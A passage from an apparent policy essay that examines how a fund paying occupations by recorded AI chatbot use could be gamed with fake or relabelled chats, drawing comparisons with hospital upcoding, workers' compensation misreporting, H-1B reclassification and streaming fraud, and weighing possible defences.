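Workers who move into an occupation code that pays well lower the payment for everyone already in it. If 10% more people claimed to be paralegals and the number of chats stayed the same, each payment would fall by about 9%. Users can also change a chat's code for free by adding a sentence such as "I'm a paralegal preparing a client's supply contract." This improves the data when it is true, because classifiers usually lack information about a chat's purpose, but an editor or an automated program can add the same sentence.

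### When fake chats pay

Whether it pays to invent chats depends on how the fund divides its money. The calculation here is an illustration with invented prices. Suppose the fund's income is a tax at rate t on total AI spending R, and the fund divides it by number of chats. Occupation *k* receives

payment<sub>k</sub> = t × R × C<sub>k</sub> / C = t × p × C<sub>k</sub>

where C<sub>k</sub> is the occupation's number of chats, C is the total, and p = R / C is the average price of a chat, with free chats counted at zero. One extra chat that costs q raises the occupation's payment by

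t × p × (1 − f) + t × q × f

where f is the occupation's share of all chats. The first part comes from other occupations, and the second is the occupation's share of the tax on the extra chat. Since f is usually tiny, the gain is about t × p. The group therefore profits from any chat that costs less than about t times the average price.

If the fund instead divides the money by spending, an occupation that spends S<sub>k</sub> receives t × R × S<sub>k</sub> / R = t × S<sub>k</sub>. Each extra dollar the occupation spends brings it t dollars, however cheap the chats are.

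The table shows what a million extra chats would cost and what they would earn the group. It is based on a 3% tax, the starting rate on revenue in Casar's bill, and a service that handles 100 billion chats a year for $10 billion, or 10 cents each on average.

| Price per chat | Cost of a million | Return if the fund counts chats | Return if the fund counts spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $3,000 | $0 |
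| 0.02 cents | $200 | $3,000 | $6 |
| 10 cents | $100,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

If the fund counts chats, the group profits from any chat that costs less than 0.3 cents, but if the fund counts spending, the group loses 97 cents of every dollar it spends.

The second result holds only if the fund taxes the same spending that it counts. Suppose it taxes every AI company but divides the money using the logs of one service, which earns 2% of the taxed revenue. With a 3% tax, a dollar spent on that service returns $0.03 / 0.02 = $1.50, so fake spending becomes profitable. Counting spending also doesn't stop people from relabelling chats they would have paid for anyway. If firms labelled $1 million of programming chats as paralegals' work, paralegals would gain $30,000 at no cost to themselves.

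A worker acting alone has almost no reason to fake chats under either rule. The $3,000 would be split among all 376,200 paralegals, so one who spent $200 on a million chats would get back less than a cent. At these prices, faking chats alone would be profitable only in an occupation with fewer than 15 members.

An organised group could do much better. If every paralegal gave a dollar to an association, it could buy about 1.9 billion chats at 0.02 cents each. If paralegals started with 0.1% of all chats, their payment would rise by about $5.5 million, or roughly $15 for each dollar they gave. That money would come from other occupations, which would then have a reason to do the same. If every occupation bought extra chats in proportion to its existing use, nobody's share would change, and the companies selling the chats would keep most of the money spent. An association that bought chats openly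 for this purpose would probably face fraud charges. It would be harder to prosecute one for asking its members to use AI more and to mention their job when they do.

### Hospital codes

Since 1984, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has paid hospitals a fixed price for each patient, set by the code for the patient's diagnosis group. Many groups come in pairs. Until 1988, hospitals used the higher-paying code for patients who had complications or were at least 70, and the lower-paying one for everyone else. Medicare then dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. Prices for the higher-paying codes rose by 11% on average and those for the lower-paying codes fell by 6%, for reasons unrelated to any change in the cost of treatment.

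Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used this reform, which changed prices for 43% of Medicare admissions, to study how hospitals respond when only the price of a code changes. The data were a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991, according to NBER's summary of the study, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011). Hospitals shifted patients into higher-paying codes, especially where the price gap had widened most, and collected an extra $330 to $425 million a year. They hardly changed how many patients they admitted with those diagnoses or how they treated them. For-profit hospitals responded most.

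Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, studied two diagnoses that doctors often find hard to tell apart, pneumonia and respiratory infection. Hospitals received about $2,000 more for respiratory infection. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit. The share fell significantly after 1996, when hospitals faced lawsuits and bad publicity. Choosing between "legal editing" and "general editing" is also a matter of judgment, and a payment could influence the choice.

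Later evidence suggests that enforcement didn't end the practice. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, analysed 38 million hospital stays in five states from 2011 to 2019. They used the relationship between patient characteristics and coding in a base year to predict how hospitals would code later patients. Stays at the highest severity level rose by 41%, against a predicted 13%, while the average length of stay remained at 4.9 days. They link the excess to $14.6 billion of payments in 2019. They treat the excess as an upper bound on upcoding, because some patients may have been sicker in ways the data didn't capture, and some hospitals may have recorded real complications more fully.

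That ambiguity is now the subject of a dispute about AI. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports that a data firm that works with insurers estimated that hospitals' AI-enabled coding added $2.3 billion in spending over three years. A hospital-side expert replied that documentation had become more accurate. The American Hospital Association, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), accuses insurers of adding unsupported diagnoses and cites a finding by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion of overpayments to private Medicare plans. Both sides have money at stake, and the codes alone can't show which is right.

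Hospitals have a stronger motive to manipulate codes than chatbot users would, because a hospital chooses the code on its own bill and keeps all the extra payment. A user could only influence the classifier and would share any gain with an entire occupation. But hospital codes are easier to check, because an auditor can compare them with the patient's chart, test results and treatment, while the text of a chat may no longer exist.

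### Job codes in insurance and visas

The rate California employers pay for workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work, depends on each worker's job class. In 1997 the rate was $0.62 per $100 of pay for clerical staff and $35.08 for low-paid roofers. Insuring a roofer who earned $30,000 cost $10,524, and reporting the same person as a clerk cut the bill to $186.

Neuhauser and Donovan (2009), in *Fraud in Workers' Compensation Payroll Reporting*, compared the payroll that employers reported in each class with an estimate from the government's household survey, in which workers describe their own jobs. Employers reported about 40% of the estimated payroll in the fifth of classes with the highest rates and more than 105% in the fifth with the lowest. Honest employers would have reported roughly 90%, because the rules exclude items such as overtime premiums. The surplus in the low-rate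 classes suggests that employers moved some of the missing payroll there, and they probably didn't report the rest.

Misreporting also rose and fell with insurance rates. Unreported payroll grew from 1–4% of the private-sector total in 1997 to 10–12% in 2003, as the average rate more than doubled, then fell to 6–9% by 2005 after reforms lowered rates. The researchers had to match survey occupations to insurance classes by hand, which must have caused some errors. But they found the same pattern within single classes as rates changed, which matching errors that stay constant over time can't easily explain.

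Honest employers paid for those who underreported their payroll, because insurers set a class's rate by dividing its injury costs by its reported payroll. If roofers' injuries cost $200,000 a year on a true payroll of $2 million, the rate should be $10 per $100. If employers report only 40% of the payroll, the rate rises to $25, which gives the remaining honest firms a reason to cheat too. An occupation fund would spread the cost of cheating similarly, because each false claimant would reduce the payments to real members.

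The comparison is weaker for employers' motives. A Californian employer saved money by using the wrong class, but a fund would pay workers. Employers would gain directly only if the programme also paid them, as Warner's bill would through grants to firms that keep or retrain staff.

Visa rules are a closer comparison because they use the same SOC codes. US employers enter a lottery for H-1B visas, which let them hire skilled foreign workers. Under a rule the Department of Homeland Security published in December 2025 (DHS, 2025), a job gets one to four entries depending on its wage level (The National Law Review, *Weighted Odds*, 2026). The level depends on how the salary compares with normal pay for that occupation in that area, so the same salary can count as high under one code and average under another.

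Penn Wharton Budget Model's *How Strategic Reclassification Can Undercut the New H-1B Lottery Design* (2026) gives the example of a software developer in Washington, DC, with an offer of $134,581. That salary falls in wage Level II for software developers, which gives two lottery entries. For computer systems analysts, a closely related O\*NET occupation, Level III starts at $129,480, so the same job and salary would get three entries under that code. Many employers wouldn't need a new job title, because nearly 70% of past software developer approvals had titles that officials had also approved under the analyst code.

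The researchers repeated this for every registration in the 2024 lottery data, allowing a switch to any of the five closest O\*NET occupations. They found that 61% could reach a higher level with no rise in pay. If all of them switched to the closest occupation that raised their level, this would cancel 42% of the pay increase the rule was meant to produce.

That measures the opportunity to move up, and the first lottery under the new rule suggests that most employers didn't take it. Wolfsdorf's *H-1B Cap Reached* reports that 17.7% of the selected registrations were at the lowest level. In the simulation, about 29% of registrations started at that level, and four fifths of those could move up. If they all had, only about 6% would have been left there. The comparison is loose, because total registrations also fell by 38.5% and the applicants may have been different.

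Legal risk probably deterred some employers. Duane Morris' *FY 2027 H-1B Lottery* (2026) warns that the SOC code, wage level and location must stay the same from registration to the visa petition. This stops employers from switching codes between the two steps, but not from choosing a doubtful code at the start and keeping it. Fisher Phillips' *DHS Releases Final H-1B Weighted Selection Rule* tells employers to check that their codes are accurate and to "stress-test job descriptions", because small changes in wording can alter the wage level. A compensation fund might deter miscoding less, because an official reviews each visa petition, which concerns one named worker, while a fund would have to check job codes for millions of people.

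### Fake entries and fake plays

The H-1B lottery has also had inflated counts. Until the 2025 lottery, each registration was a separate chance, so a worker had better odds if several employers registered them. According to the *FY 2024 H-1B Registration Update* (2023) from USCIS, which runs the lottery, registrations for people with more than one rose from 28,125 in the 2021 lottery (10% of the total) to 408,891 in the 2024 lottery (54%). Some of these people had several real job offers, but the agency suspected that companies were working together and made referrals for prosecution.

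The agency then drew people instead of registrations, so extra entries no longer helped. Registrations fell by 38.6% in a year, and the average per person fell from 1.70 to 1.06, although about the same number of people took part (USCIS, 2024). Investigations may have contributed, but the fall was mostly in duplicates, so the switch to drawing people must explain much of it.

Music streaming has the same weakness as a fund that counts chats. Services pay royalties from a limited pool, so fake plays take money from real musicians, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Michael Smith, from North Carolina, used AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs and set up thousands of fake accounts to play them. He needed that many songs because the services would have noticed a huge number of plays of one track (The Washington Times, 2026). Prosecutors say the scheme reached 661,000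 plays a day and earned more than $10 million between 2017 and 2024 (Electronic Groove, 2026). Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit over $8 million (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m using hundreds of thousands of AI*).

The streaming service Deezer, which has tools to detect AI-made music, says such songs account for more than half of new uploads but only 1 to 3% of plays (June figures, The Next Web, 2026). Up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* (2026).

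Smith kept the royalties from his fake plays, but someone who faked paralegals' chats would share the proceeds with every paralegal. Fake chats would therefore need an organiser with a larger stake, such as an association, a union or a firm that takes a cut. They would also be harder to spot than fake plays, because a person can listen to only so much music in a day, while companies sell API access so that programs can send thousands of requests.

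### What payments would do to the data

Paying by a code makes the code less useful for measuring anything else. In the hospital data that Crespin and colleagues studied, one code for a type of heart failure appeared on 2.7% of heart failure and shock stays in 2016 and 20.6% in 2019. Anyone using it to track the disease would find a nearly eightfold rise. Insurers found a similar pattern in diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth, according to HealthLeaders. At the hospitals where coding grew fastest, the share of maternity stays with that diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3% in under three years, while treatment often didn't change to match the more severe codes.

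The occupational usage data could deteriorate much faster, because a chat costs far less than a hospital stay. In the paralegals' association example, the 1.9 billion bought chats would raise the occupation's recorded use almost twentyfold without changing paralegals' work.

Fake chats could lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate AI's effect on employment. If the chats were unrelated to job losses, they would blur the difference between occupations with heavy and light AI use and tend to hide any real effect. But workers in a shrinking occupation have the most reason to organise fake chats. Recorded AI use would then rise because jobs were disappearing, and researchers running a regression could conclude that AI was destroying the jobs even if the cause was something else.

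Honest users could also make the data inconsistent over time. If a fund asked people to mention their occupation and millions did, classifiers would assign similar chats to different tasks from one month to the next. Nobody could recode the older chats to match, because they don't contain that information.

### Which defences would work

Audits change behaviour, as the fall in expensive pneumonia codes after 1996 suggests, but only if the auditor checks often and has a reason to find problems. In California, insurers have to audit their larger customers. Neuhauser and Donovan argue that an insurer that audits strictly drives cheats to its competitors and attracts no extra honest customers, because the recommended rates are the same for the whole industry. The state's rating bureau checks insurers' work by re-auditing about 3,000 of 600,000 policies a year. When the chance of a re-audit is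 one in 200, a penalty has to be about 200 times the gain to deter someone who thinks only about money. AI companies would make poor auditors for a similar reason, because they earn revenue from paying customers' fake chats.

Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies that run the models keep their own count of tokens for the tax authority. If nobody could verify a company's count, the authority would charge the normal amount for that type of model, and if that also failed, auditors would inspect how the model generates its text. The first two stages depend on unsolved research problems, so for now only the inspection would work. To find companies that run open models on their own machines, without a cloud company, they suggest registering advanced chips. These measures would verify how many tokens a company sold, but not whose work the tokens were used to do.

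An independent body could run the classifier, which would take the choice of prompt away from AI companies. It would need the text of the chats, so users would lose privacy. Publishing its rules would let people word their requests to fit, but keeping them secret would make it hard for a paralegal to contest a wrong code. Fake chats would be possible either way, because a fake request for a contract review looks the same as a real one.

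Freezing the categories would stop professional bodies from seeking narrow codes, but it would also leave out new kinds of work. Employers and workers could still choose among the existing codes, as in the visa example.

Lagged data would prevent fake chats only if it came from before anyone knew about the rule. A fund that divided its money by 2025 usage would give nobody a reason to fake chats in 2027. But it couldn't respond to an occupation that AI began to affect in 2028, and updating the data would give people a reason to fake chats again. A two-year lag alone would do little to discourage them, because at an interest rate of 5%, the 0.3 cents that a fake chat earns would still be worth 0.27 cents today.

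Capping the number of chats counted per person is more promising, since it resembles the H-1B agency's switch to counting people. If the fund counted at most five chats a week from each user, the paralegals' association would need more than seven million fake users to have its 1.9 billion chats counted. The cap wouldn't work without verified identities, as Smith's thousands of accounts suggest, and verifying them would mean linking people's legal names to their chatbot accounts. The fund could instead cap the payment to each occupation. That would limit how much a group could gain from fake chats, but groups below the cap would still gain from them.

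If payments don't depend on usage, people have no reason to fake chats. They would still cheat in other ways. Under wage insurance, for example, a worker and a new employer could agree to understate the new wage and split the extra payment. But that wage can be checked against other records. Neuhauser and Donovan recommend comparing what employers tell insurers with the payroll they report for tax and unemployment insurance, where the same worker's pay should appear.
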